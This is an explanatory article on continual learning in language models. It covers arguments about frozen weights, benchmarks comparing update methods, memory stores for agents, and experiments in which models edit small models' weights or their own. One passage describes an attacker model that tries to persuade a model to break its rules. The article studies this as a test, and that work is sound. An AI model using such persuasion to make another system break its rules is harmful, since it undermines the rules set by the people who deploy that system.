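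Keeping and combining what is learned does matter within a game, since each level builds on the last. The foundation also ran Astra on an advanced harness that let it write programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat, then one to predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. This is continual learning on a very small scale, with program files as the external memory. (The human testers had no such tools.)

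But a model that has won 54 games starts the 55th with the same weights and no notes from the others, so the benchmark can't measure whether it would improve with experience or forget the first game while learning the second. To test this, researchers would have to let the model keep its notes while playing the games in sequence, then have it replay the early ones, as they have done with other kinds of tasks.

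### Memory as one ability in ten

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, includes memory of this kind in its test. It defines AGI by ten equally weighted abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human intelligence. They include mathematics, reasoning, vision, speed and long-term memory storage, which is the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it. The memory tasks include recalling the gist of a story and consistently applying a particular user's corrections, later and without a reminder. The second task is close to what Patel wanted from an AI editor.

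*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) says that many current models score 0% for storage and use huge context windows or external retrieval to "fake persistence". "Fake" is too harsh if notes that bring lasting improvement count as learning.

Reynolds objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage gets nine points from the two together, but he doubts that a system which retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes a related criticism. Because an extreme weakness in one ability usually impairs the whole in people, the paper proposes combining the scores in ways that penalise a severe deficit. One way is to use the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. If a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 1% on memory storage, its ordinary average is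 about 81%, but its geometric mean is about 57%. With 0% on storage, its geometric mean would be zero.

Both averages describe a system at one moment, so neither tests whether memory could supply the other nine abilities. If it could, a system with good storage should do better on those nine after a year at work than on its first day. Scoring the same system on both dates, with no new training from its developer in between, would test this more directly.

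## Learning without changing the weights: theory and experiments

Patel thinks a model has to store lasting lessons in its weights, while Lambert and Amodei expect better memory or longer contexts to provide most of what is needed. In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, published a theoretical argument for Patel's view.

### Why imitating a learner doesn't produce a learner

Byrnes starts with programs that clearly do keep learning, such as DeepMind's DQN and AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself. Each has one rule for choosing the next move and another for permanently changing its weights based on the results. AlphaZero starts with random weights and sees no expert games, yet it reaches expert level because each thing it learns helps it learn the next. Byrnes thinks that people who discuss language models often reduce continual learning to keeping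 track of information. He argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years a 15-year-old needs to become a leading expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

Pre-training teaches a language model to imitate people by predicting what they write. Byrnes doubts that this imitation would also give the model people's ability to learn continually. Byrnes's test case is a recording of DQN as it learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. Suppose a developer trains a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict each of DQN's moves, then freezes its weights and lets it play for ten million more steps. Byrnes expects it to play like the DQN in the recording but not to find strategies that the recording lacks. The real DQN could find them, because its weights would keep changing.

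With unlimited computing power, an imitator could do better by considering every possible program. The one that best predicted the moves would be DQN itself, including its learning rule. A real transformer ends up with whatever fixed weights come closest to predicting the moves. To keep pace with DQN, it would have to reproduce millions of changes to another network's weights while its own stayed the same. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out.

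He accepts that a frozen model may manage a few such steps, perhaps as much as a person learns in a minute. It can also imitate a man who knows no category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics) and the same man after a month of studying it. But he thinks it can't imitate the process by which the man learned, at least not well enough to apply it to a field that nobody has written about.

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, which an argument about imitation doesn't obviously cover. Byrnes conceded to a commenter that he had been a bit sloppy about this. Another commenter suggested that the real limit is in the transformer's design, so it applies no matter how the weights were set.

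Some researchers claim that models trained on recordings of other agents learned how to learn. Byrnes replies that these studies confuse learning how to learn with learning what the teacher found out. If you watch a friend spend an hour finding an opponent's weak point in a video game, and then win in five minutes yourself, you have only learned your friend's trick. A better test would stop the recording while the teacher was still improving and check whether the student went on to beat everything it had seen. One commenter offered a study as a counterexample, then agreed that its graph didn't show the student doing this. Another reported a small success with a recurrent network, which carries a running state from one step to the next. He trained it to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines over 50 choices, and it kept learning up to the 100th. This task was much shorter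 and simpler than a complicated game with millions of steps.

### A model that has never met linear algebra

Byrnes says he often brings up a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices. Developers would remove everything that mentions or depends on linear algebra from a model's training data, train the model, and then put several textbooks on the subject in its context window. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

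He expects it to fail because the subject's concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector, for example, is a list of numbers that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses. That definition is useless to a reader who doesn't know how a matrix acts on a list of numbers. A student studies for weeks before she reaches eigenvectors, and by then her brain has changed so that she understands sentences that once meant nothing to her, whereas the model's weights don't change as it reads.

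The design of a transformer makes this worse. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below, and one pass through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but nothing from layer 7 can reach layer 4, even for a later token. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps of reasoning a pass can contain.

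Suppose a model has 40 layers and needs six of them to work out each new concept from the previous one. It can work out six concepts in sequence, but a seventh would need 42 layers. A longer textbook doesn't help, because the model processes the extra pages in parallel through the same 40 layers.

### Whether notes can carry a concept forward

A commenter replied that the limit applies only within a single pass. Each token the model writes goes back into its first layer, so a 40-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 40,000 sequential steps. It could work out what a matrix is and write a clear explanation, which its early layers could then process quickly. The key-value cache, the model's working record of its context window, would hold the new concept much as changed weights would.

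The commenter thought reinforcement learning could strengthen this ability. It could reward a model for writing analogies that suit its own early layers, for trying several explanations and for noticing when it has failed to understand one. But he agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, and he wasn't sure pre-training would develop the necessary mechanisms.

Byrnes answered that a model's notes are just more textbook material. The real textbooks already explain matrices well, and on each new pass the model has to make sense of the longer text with the same layers and the same weights. He argues that if a mathematician could send her notes back in time to herself before she had studied the subject, her younger self would still need weeks to learn it.

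The disagreement is about whether a written passage can let a model recover an idea in fewer layers than it took to work the idea out. It clearly can for a simple result, since a model that has calculated 347 × 28 and written down 9,716 doesn't have to multiply again. A concept is harder to convey in writing, because understanding eigenvectors includes recognising when an unfamiliar problem calls for them. Each token also carries only about 17 bits if there are 100,000 to choose from, far less than the model's internal state. Because a model can write many tokens, the limit on layers doesn't prove that notes must fail, but it is a reason to expect them to be an inefficient way to learn concepts that build on one another.

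Many capability gaps don't involve new concepts. A podcaster's taste in clips may be unusual, but a model can describe it using ideas it already has. Byrnes himself thinks that a model that has read billions of lines of code can complete an eight-hour programming task by recombining what it knows. His critic added that even AI research may need few new concepts for now, because fields such as statistics and computer science already supply so many. If Byrnes is right, the gaps that a frozen model can't close are mostly in work that creates new fields or depends on very unfamiliar ones.

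### Models trained only on old texts

Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it. Asking a modern model to pretend it doesn't know the subject wouldn't be a fair substitute, because such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Researchers can come closer by training a model only on old texts and then showing it something more recent.

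*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model of this kind. Talkie has 13 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They tested whether a model whose training text predates digital computers could learn Python from examples in its context window. They gave each model a few randomly chosen Python functions, then 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test.

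Models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slowly as they got larger. Their correct answers were all either single simple lines, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example. In one case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the original and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions.

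The scoring is generous, because one success in 100 attempts is enough. A model with only a 3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would get credit for it about 95% of the time. Also, unlike in linear algebra, a reader learning Python can copy the form of a short program without understanding much of the theory. The result fits Byrnes's prediction, since the model adapted what it was shown and built little on it. But a model with 13 billion weights might do badly for other reasons.

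One of these is the quality of the old texts. The software that converted scanned pages into characters made many mistakes. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Some of Talkie's weakness at Python may therefore come from errors in the English text it was trained on.

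Knowledge from after a model's cutoff date also leaks into its training data. An earlier version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-weight version contains some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. Misdated documents and old books with modern introductions can cause this. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for such leaks, which measures how much probability a model assigns to descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. In the old-text models the paper covers, the descriptions became less probable for events from around each model's cutoff date onward, as expected if the filtering mostly worked.

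Talkie isn't suited to Byrnes's own example, because mathematicians developed matrices in the 19th century and Talkie's training texts may well discuss them. For a closer test, researchers could give a larger model trained on old text a long introduction to a later subject, such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computation, and ask it questions that the introduction doesn't answer. They could then fine-tune a copy of the model on the same introduction and ask it the same questions. If the copy did much better, that would support Byrnes's view that understanding has to be in the weights.

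### Eight ways of updating the same model

Most jobs don't require learning a new branch of mathematics. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of helping a model adapt to more ordinary changes. They mostly used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reasoning before answering switched off. They presented material in stages, updated the model after each stage and tested it on all of them, including those it had not yet seen.

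Two of the methods leave the weights alone. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a playbook of written advice. Four methods change all the weights:

- SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers.
- SDFT also trains on new material, but pulls the model towards the answers its previous version would have given.
- GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that has the model answer each question several times and strengthens the better answers.
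- SDPO trains the model to prefer the better of its own answers to the worse.

The remaining two compress context. Cartridges trains a compact stand-in for a long text, and In-place TTT temporarily changes some weights for each input.

In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then about biology, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. ACE was slightly steadier. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. The compression methods forgot less than the prompt-based methods but learned little.

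Some of this forgetting may be superficial. Each subject required its own answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero. Instructions rewritten for biology could ruin the finance score by changing how the model formats its answers, even if the model could still do the calculations. A harness that kept separate instructions for each subject might avoid the problem, though it would have to recognise which set to use.

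The second experiment used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. A good learner would update those facts and leave the others alone. GEPA did best on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO learned some of the changes without this trade-off, and its best gain, 6.2 points, was the largest of any method that changed the weights.

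These results are weaker than they look. Many Wikipedia edits only change an entry's formatting or wording, so there was often no new fact to learn. Harrington and colleagues made a version of the test that removed such edits and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. On this version, SDFT no longer damaged unchanged facts, but it also showed no sign of having learned the changed ones. SDPO and GRPO both reached about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with about 0.17 for the untrained model. GEPA's success in the original test also needs a caveat, because it chose among prompts by their scores on changed facts from the validation set. Its loss of 0.06 on unchanged facts is about three questions out of 50.

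The third experiment had a much noisier signal. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO got worse, probably because it strengthened answers that had been right by luck. GEPA added general advice about financial analysis that didn't help with later years. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, compared with 50% for random guessing. But there were only 50 test reports per year, and by the end few future years remained. On 50 reports, random guessing would get at least 31 (62%) right about 6% of the time.

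| What changes | Methods that did best | Methods that did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | SDFT | GEPA, ACE |
| Individual facts | GEPA for new facts, GRPO for new facts without damage to old ones | SDFT |
| A noisy trend over years | SDFT, Cartridges | GEPA, ACE, GRPO |

No method was always best, and the one that best preserved old knowledge was poor at replacing facts that had become false. An employee has to preserve knowledge and replace outdated facts, and has to tell which is needed. The comparison doesn't support a general conclusion for or against changing the weights, particularly for larger models that reason before they answer.

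In a fourth experiment, closer to office work, an agent had to complete chains of tasks in a web application, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The researchers didn't test the playbook on separate chains, so some of the gain may come from advice about the chains it was built from. Without training, the smaller Qwen3-8B completed no chains longer than one step. After fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger model, it completed 40% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step ones.

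Harrington and colleagues also tested three other models without any updates. On three-step chains in Gmail, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 7% of the time with a context window of a million tokens, while DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded 30% of the time with a window one-eighth that size. These models differ in many other ways, but the result is a reason not to treat the size of a context window as a measure of how well a model can learn from what is in it.

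### An agent that writes rules after each conversation

External memory lets a frozen model accumulate experience, because its notes last from one conversation to the next. Researchers have built such systems since at least 2023, when Reflexion had agents write comments on their own failed attempts and Voyager stored useful programs in a library of skills. Memory files in commercial products rely on the same principle.

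Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested how much an agent could learn in this way from feedback on its work. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used, so they have an interest in the outcome. The test had 97 banking tasks, each a conversation with a simulated customer. The agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents and then take the right actions. It succeeded if the bank's database ended up exactly as it should. The agent tried each task four times, trying all of them once before repeating any.

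The main agent was Mistral Large, a model that a company can run on its own computers. Tablan and colleagues gave it different kinds of help:

- With no memory, it could search the policy documents but started afresh each time.
- With stored experience, it learned after each conversation only whether it had succeeded. It saved a rule after a success and a warning about what to avoid after a failure.
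- With stored instructions, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, and wrote a rule from it.
- With a borrowed store, it could read but not change the rules that a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, had written in its own run with corrections.

Each rule paired a situation with the action to take. The agent filed each rule under a question that a future agent might ask, and had to search the store to retrieve it. A program rejected any rule written from a correction if the rule left out an essential detail, such as the name of a bank product.

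| Mistral Large's memory | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Chance that a success repeated on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 13 of 97 | 0.61 |
| Stored experience | 0.103 | 16 of 97 | 0.88 |
| Stored instructions | 0.170 | 32 of 97 | 0.65 |
| Sonnet's store | 0.289 | 51 of 97 | 0.65 |

Memory made little difference on the agent's first attempt at a task, before it had stored a lesson from that task. The agent solved 6 tasks without memory, 5 with stored experience and 9 with stored instructions. By the fourth attempt, it solved 14 with experience and 23 with instructions, but it did not improve without memory. Sonnet did the same test with corrections and went from 26 tasks to 48. Its average success rate was 0.397, compared with 0.248 without memory, so the method also helps a stronger model.

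The last column is harder to interpret. An agent with no memory can't retain anything, but it still repeated 61% of its successes because some tasks are easy enough to pass repeatedly. With stored instructions, the agent repeated 65%, which is barely higher. With stored experience, it repeated 88%, but its successes included fewer of the hard tasks, which an agent is more likely to fail next time. These estimates are all rough because they rest on few successes. The evidence is better for Sonnet, which repeated 83% of its successes with stored instructions and 70% without memory, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

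The agent also lost little of what it could already do. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral solved at least once without memory, it solved 11 with stored experience and 10 with stored instructions, a drop small enough to be due to chance. But notes can fail in other ways. Tablan and colleagues cite Zahn and Chana's finding that compaction lost 60% of the facts in a model's context.

### Why a better teacher beat more practice

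Without memory, Mistral never solved 84 of the 97 tasks. It solved 5 of those 84 with stored experience and 22 with stored instructions. The amount of practice was the same in both cases, and the difference came from the feedback, because a correction, unlike a verdict, gives the whole answer.

In an invented example, a task has 20 plausible solutions and the agent tries a different one each time. If it learns only that each attempt failed, it has a 20% chance of finding the right one within four attempts, however careful its notes are. If someone shows it the right solution after the first failure, it can succeed on the second attempt, provided it recognises the situation when it comes up again.

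Sonnet's store improved on this partly because it was full from the start. Mistral's own store began empty, and failures in the first round lowered its average. In its fourth round, Mistral solved 23 tasks with its own instructions, compared with about 28 in an average round with Sonnet's. Most of the gap between 0.170 and 0.289 therefore seems to come from the head start.

Sonnet had also solved more tasks while building its store, including 49 of the 84 that had defeated Mistral, so its rules for those 49 had led to at least one success or recorded one. It may have written better rules too, for instance by picking out the detail that distinguishes one customer's problem from a similar one. Both models received the correct actions after their failures, so Sonnet wasn't the only source of answers. The study didn't include a run in which Mistral read its own finished store from the first attempt,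 which would help to separate the effect of the rules' quality from that of the head start.

Knowledge also passed in the other direction, from Mistral to the much stronger Sonnet. Sonnet's success rate rose from 0.248 to 0.314 when it read the rules Mistral had written. Mistral had seen corrections for tasks that Sonnet couldn't solve alone, and its store of rules preserved some of them. This modestly supports Patel's idea of copies that pool what they learn, since rules are much easier to share than changes to the weights.

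Having a rule was often not enough to solve a task. On the 49 tasks that Sonnet had solved and Mistral could not solve on its own, Mistral succeeded in only about 31% of its attempts with Sonnet's store. It may have failed to find the right rule, or found it and misapplied it. Even when the test's designers put the essential policy documents directly into the context window, the best models tested succeeded only about 40% of the time. Byrnes similarly argues that a prehistoric man with a database drawn from 1,000 textbooks still couldn't start inventing a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

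Each task's solution also stayed the same across its four attempts, although the simulated customer's wording varied. Tablan and colleagues argue that the agent wasn't just storing answers, because it had to recognise the situation each time and the rules worked for a different model. But they didn't test whether the rules helped with new kinds of task, and one of their results suggests the rules didn't help. During the first round, the agent had stored lessons from most of the earlier tasks by the time it reached the later ones, yet it did about as well as an agent with no memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. An agent that learns this way can close a recurring gap, but it would have to learn each of the 97 rules separately, whereas the keystone claim requires earlier lessons to make later ones easier.

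## Experiments that change the weights of existing models

Unlike the rules that Mistral often failed to use, a lesson stored in the weights doesn't have to be looked up, but storing it there may damage the model's existing abilities. Experiments that change the weights therefore have to measure losses in ability as well as gains.

### Measuring what a model forgets

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting in Qwen3-8B, the small model that Harrington and colleagues also used. Qwen had to follow several complicated rules while a second model, the attacker, tried to persuade it to break them, changing tactics as Qwen improved. Before training, the attacker reduced Qwen's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%.

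Qwen met 100 scenarios, once each, in five batches of 20. CLaaS, short for "continual learning as a service", recorded the conversations and trained a small set of additional weights in the background, which it then loaded into the running model. After each batch, the researchers saved a copy of the model and tested it on all five batches. They calculated forgetting as follows:

*forgetting = average over the first four batches of (best score since training on the batch − final score)*

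If a model scores 70% on a batch just after training on it, 74% later and 68% at the end, that counts as 6 points of forgetting, the drop from 74% to 68%. The table gives averages over nine runs.

| Method | Score on batches not yet seen | Forgetting | Final score on all batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in the context window | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
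| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

The last three methods are forms of reinforcement learning that change the weights. SDPO did best, probably in part because it also learns from written feedback, while the other two use only a score. Even a frozen model can forget, because its answers to old scenarios can change whenever the examples in its context window change.

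The formula exaggerates forgetting because it compares the final score with the best of several earlier ones. If a model's true ability never changed but each score had a random error of about 5 points, the formula would still show about 4.5 points of forgetting on average. Much of SDPO's 4.2 points of forgetting could therefore be noise.

The final scores include scenarios that the model had trained on, so the scores on unseen batches are better evidence of learning. SDPO's 61.2% is impressive after so few conversations. But all 100 scenarios were of one kind, so this measure would not detect whether a model that learned to resist manipulation had become worse at algebra.

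*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes research in which repeated fine-tuning weakened models' domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Among models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost more. Another study in the survey found that some forgetting is spurious, meaning that the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. Freezing the network's lowest layers largely prevented this kind of loss. A lower test score therefore doesn't prove that training has erased anything. To find out, researchers can check whether a little retraining restores the score.

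### Why a model's own answers do less damage

Hou and colleagues distinguish off-policy training, which uses examples from elsewhere, from on-policy training, which uses answers the current model wrote. Off-policy training tends to pull a model far from its original behaviour and cause more forgetting than on-policy training does.

Part of the reason is that outside examples contain much besides the lesson. Suppose a worked algebra solution begins with "Observe", and the model would have begun with that word 1% of the time and with "First" 60% of the time. With the usual training loss, the push on the correct token's score equals one minus the probability the model gave that token, so "Observe" gets a push of 0.99, while "First" would have got 0.40. The choice of opening word has nothing to do with algebra, but training on it changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks.

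When the model writes the solution itself, it already assigns most of the tokens a high probability. Training can then strengthen the steps that led to a right answer and weaken those that led to a wrong one, with little change to how the model normally writes.

This caution limits what a model can learn. If a model never produces the right answer, there is no success to strengthen. Someone has to show it an example, give it a hint or break the task into easier steps. A method that stays close to a model's old behaviour may also preserve outdated information, as SDFT did with the Wikipedia facts in the comparison by Harrington and colleagues.

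CLaaS departs slightly from on-policy training because it reuses old conversations. With SDPO, a conversation could contribute to training for up to 50 updates after it took place, which helps explain how the model learned from only 100 scenarios. Reuse has a limit, though, because the model's weights have changed since it produced the old conversations. REINFORCE++ improved as the maximum age of conversations rose to 25 updates but became unstable at 50.

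### Training in lessons from experience

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, combine notes with changes to the weights. Their method, from Microsoft Research, repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts tasks while in use, and the system records its actions and the text it receives in reply.
2. The model reads the records one at a time and adds general lessons to a list, such as a guess at a rule or a strategy.
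3. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, gets the list in its context window. The model being trained, the student, responds to similar situations without the list, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The updated model goes back into use and collects new records.

Nobody has to mark the attempts or supply correct answers. For each token of the student's response, the penalty is:

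*penalty = Σ s × log(s ÷ t)*

Here *s* is the student's probability for a possible token, and *t* is the teacher's. Suppose the student would move left with a probability of 0.8 and right with 0.2, while the teacher, which has a note about what lies to the left, gives 0.3 and 0.7. The penalty is then about 0.53. Where the note makes no difference, the probabilities match and the penalty is zero, so training concentrates on the choices that the note affects.

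Dong and colleagues tested the method on two games without explaining the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid and has to avoid two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a six-by-six grid.

| Game and model | No lessons | Lessons in the context window | Lessons trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
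| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |

In both games the trained model did better without the list than the original model did with it. One likely reason is that training let the model practise applying the lessons in many situations. Extracting the lessons first also mattered. When the researchers used raw records of Sokoban games instead, the model scored 10.9% with the records in its context window and 7.8% after training on them, barely above its original score.

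Lessons from a stronger model worked less well. Qwen3-1.7B reached only 22.7% when it trained on lessons that the larger Qwen3-4B had extracted from its own Frozen Lake games. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's strategies may have been too difficult for the smaller one. In the banking tests, by contrast, Mistral did best with Sonnet's rules. But many of those rules came from corrections, while the lessons about the games were guesses from play.

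To study forgetting, Dong and colleagues trained another student on answers that the teacher had written. They then tested both students on IF-Eval, which measures instruction following and is unrelated to the games. The student that trained on its own answers stayed close to its original score, while the other got steadily worse. The teacher was the same model with a list of lessons, so even training on answers slightly different from the student's own caused forgetting. The comparison covered one small model and 40 updates.

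Frozen Lake may be a seriously limited test of generalization because it has so few possible maps. In the standard game, the start and goal are in opposite corners, which leaves seven squares for the two holes and only 21 possible layouts. If that holds here, the 128 test maps must include many repeats, and 1,280 or more training games probably covered nearly all the layouts. Sokoban is a better test because its grid is larger.

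The method also learned slowly and stopped far short of mastery. The shortest route across the Frozen Lake grid takes four moves, and a person who knew that H marked a hole would usually find it at once. After more than a thousand games, the model still failed about two-thirds of the time. But it worked out rules that nobody had told it and improved its play without the list. This is the clearest case here of a new skill learned from experience, although a very small one.

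### Writing documents into the weights

A new employee also has to learn many facts that are already written down. Fine-tuning a model on a document's exact wording mainly teaches it to continue that wording, which prepares it poorly for questions that ask about the same facts in a different way.

SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in June 2025, has a model write its own training data and then train on it, according to The Rio Times. Given a memo saying that a firm has moved its payroll date from the 28th to the 25th, the model might write that staff now get paid three days earlier, that managers have less time to approve overtime, and that the 28th is no longer correct. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to use the kinds of rewriting that led to better results after training.

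Although the model writes this material itself, training on it isn't on-policy in the sense that protects old abilities, because the model has the memo in its context window while writing. Without the memo, it would assign a low probability to many of the same sentences, which is why it can learn from them. The ordinary risk of forgetting therefore remains, particularly if the model is trained on one document after another.

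Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026, avoids a separate training run for each document. A second network reads the document and immediately produces a small weight update for the main model. Like CLaaS, Doc-to-LoRA uses LoRA, which replaces a full matrix of changes with the product of two thin matrices. For example, a full update to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while thin matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 contain 65,536 in total, about 0.4% as many.

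This would reduce the consolidation time in the earlier sum for closing a gap almost to nothing. The second network needs extensive training, but only once, before anyone gives it a document, much as pre-training prepares a model to learn in context. The main model gains the document's content but not necessarily the ability to apply it, so quickly storing a linear algebra textbook would not by itself answer Byrnes's objection. A company with a thousand documents would also need the thousand updates not to interfere with one another.

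### A frontier model repairs a small one

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues described a way to change a model's weights without training. They asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematical ability of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model. Astra could analyse the model's weights with programs and run it on practice problems, with a limit of 50 passes, but it couldn't use gradients, which training normally uses to calculate how to change each weight.

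Astra found that the model tended to repeat itself until it reached its length limit, a fault that Qwen's developers warn about in its documentation. Astra traced the loops to a pattern of activity that two of the model's layers produced, and subtracted that pattern from part of each layer's output weights. The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on an instruction-following test tripled.

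The share of the model's answers that ran into the length limit fell from 93.0% before the edit to 33.1% after it. A model that rarely finishes an answer will score badly even if it is good at mathematics. In *A Bias in Disguise* (2026), the unedited model scored 41.0% on the same test with its private reasoning switched off, which is good evidence that it was fairly capable at mathematics. Most of Astra's gain therefore looks like the recovery of an ability the model already had.

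*A Bias in Disguise* also shows that the size of the gain depends on the generation settings. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens and no penalty for repetition, Astra's edit raised the score only from about 15% to 19%. Ordinary gradient training found an edit of similar size that reached about 45% under the same conditions.

### Replication and the temperature control

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor and set his grading rules in advance. Claude raised the small model's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 51.4% with a budget of 10 passes, 55.2% with 25 and 58.1% with 50. The central result is therefore not limited to Astra or to the team that first reported it.

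Claude instead edited the model's final stage to change how likely the word "Wait" and the marker that ends private reasoning were to appear. It also rescaled the scores the model uses to choose each token, which makes the model's choices more random, just as raising the ordinary temperature setting would.

More randomness can break a loop. Suppose a model has started to repeat a 20-token sentence, and at each step it gives the repeated token a probability of 99% and a single alternative the other 1%. It will repeat the whole sentence about 82% of the time. Halving the gap between the two tokens' scores lowers the probability of each repeated token to about 91%, and the model then repeats the whole sentence only about 15% of the time. Kundu found that the rescaling alone brought the MATH-500 score to between 20.9% and 22.1%, and accounted for nearly all of the gain in following instructions.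 A user could therefore have got part of Claude's improvement by raising the sampling temperature.

Neither editor could improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely falls into loops. Its score fell by 0.8 points after Claude's edits, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An editor with a general ability to write mathematical skill into language models should have improved Gemma too.

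Some of the other experiments did give small networks abilities they had lacked. Claude edited a network that had never got a simulated car up a hill, and the edited network succeeded in all 1,024 attempts. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that Astra wrote a network from scratch that scored 517 in a version of the video game Breakout, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning. In two other games, though, the network trained for 500 million steps did better than Astra's.

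These skills are new to the small networks, but the larger models supplied them. Every network that Claude edited or wrote without practice for these control tasks used a textbook method. Such editing can pass on knowledge the editor already has, much as a developer can build in a skill, but it provides little evidence that a system could use the same technique to acquire a skill that neither it nor its editor knows.

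The original experiments also vary in quality. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) points out that some are based on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers to toy problems. The repaired models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, said in an article carried by Hindustan Times that Astra could probably do this only because its training had included earlier experiments of the same kind by people.

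### A model that edits itself

Astra was far more intelligent than the model it repaired, so its success doesn't show that a system can improve itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights edit its own weights. The best edit, mentioned earlier, added 6.6 points. In each session the model could write code to inspect and change its weights, and could run itself up to 20 times. It compared the edited and unedited versions on the same problems with the same random choices, so that luck affected both equally.

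In one session, the model learned at the start that 80.5% of its answers had run out of space before they were finished. Of the answers it did finish, 96% were correct, though these may have been to easier problems. It first changed some of its later layers, and the results got worse. It then calculated the average difference in its layer 8 activity between 20 answers that finished and 20 that didn't, and weakened that pattern in the layer by 5%. This raised its accuracy on new problems by 1.1 points.

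Fan and colleagues then added a check on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit an edit. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions they report with this check. The other three produced gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, though the smallest could easily be chance. The best edit simply increased one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, which probably made those layers' record of earlier text fade faster.

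The paper reports that the accuracy of the model in use only rose over the eight sessions. This is true, but each new edit replaced the previous one, and the three gains came from separate attempts that happened to occur in order from smallest to largest. Any three different gains have a one-in-six chance of occurring in that order.

The model's own diagnosis suggests that these gains, too, came mostly from recovering ability it already had. Before the edits, one answer repeated the same sentence 549 times without reaching a conclusion, and after them fewer answers ran out of space. The 6.6-point increase is still useful to anyone who needs the answers, but it isn't evidence that the model learned any mathematics.

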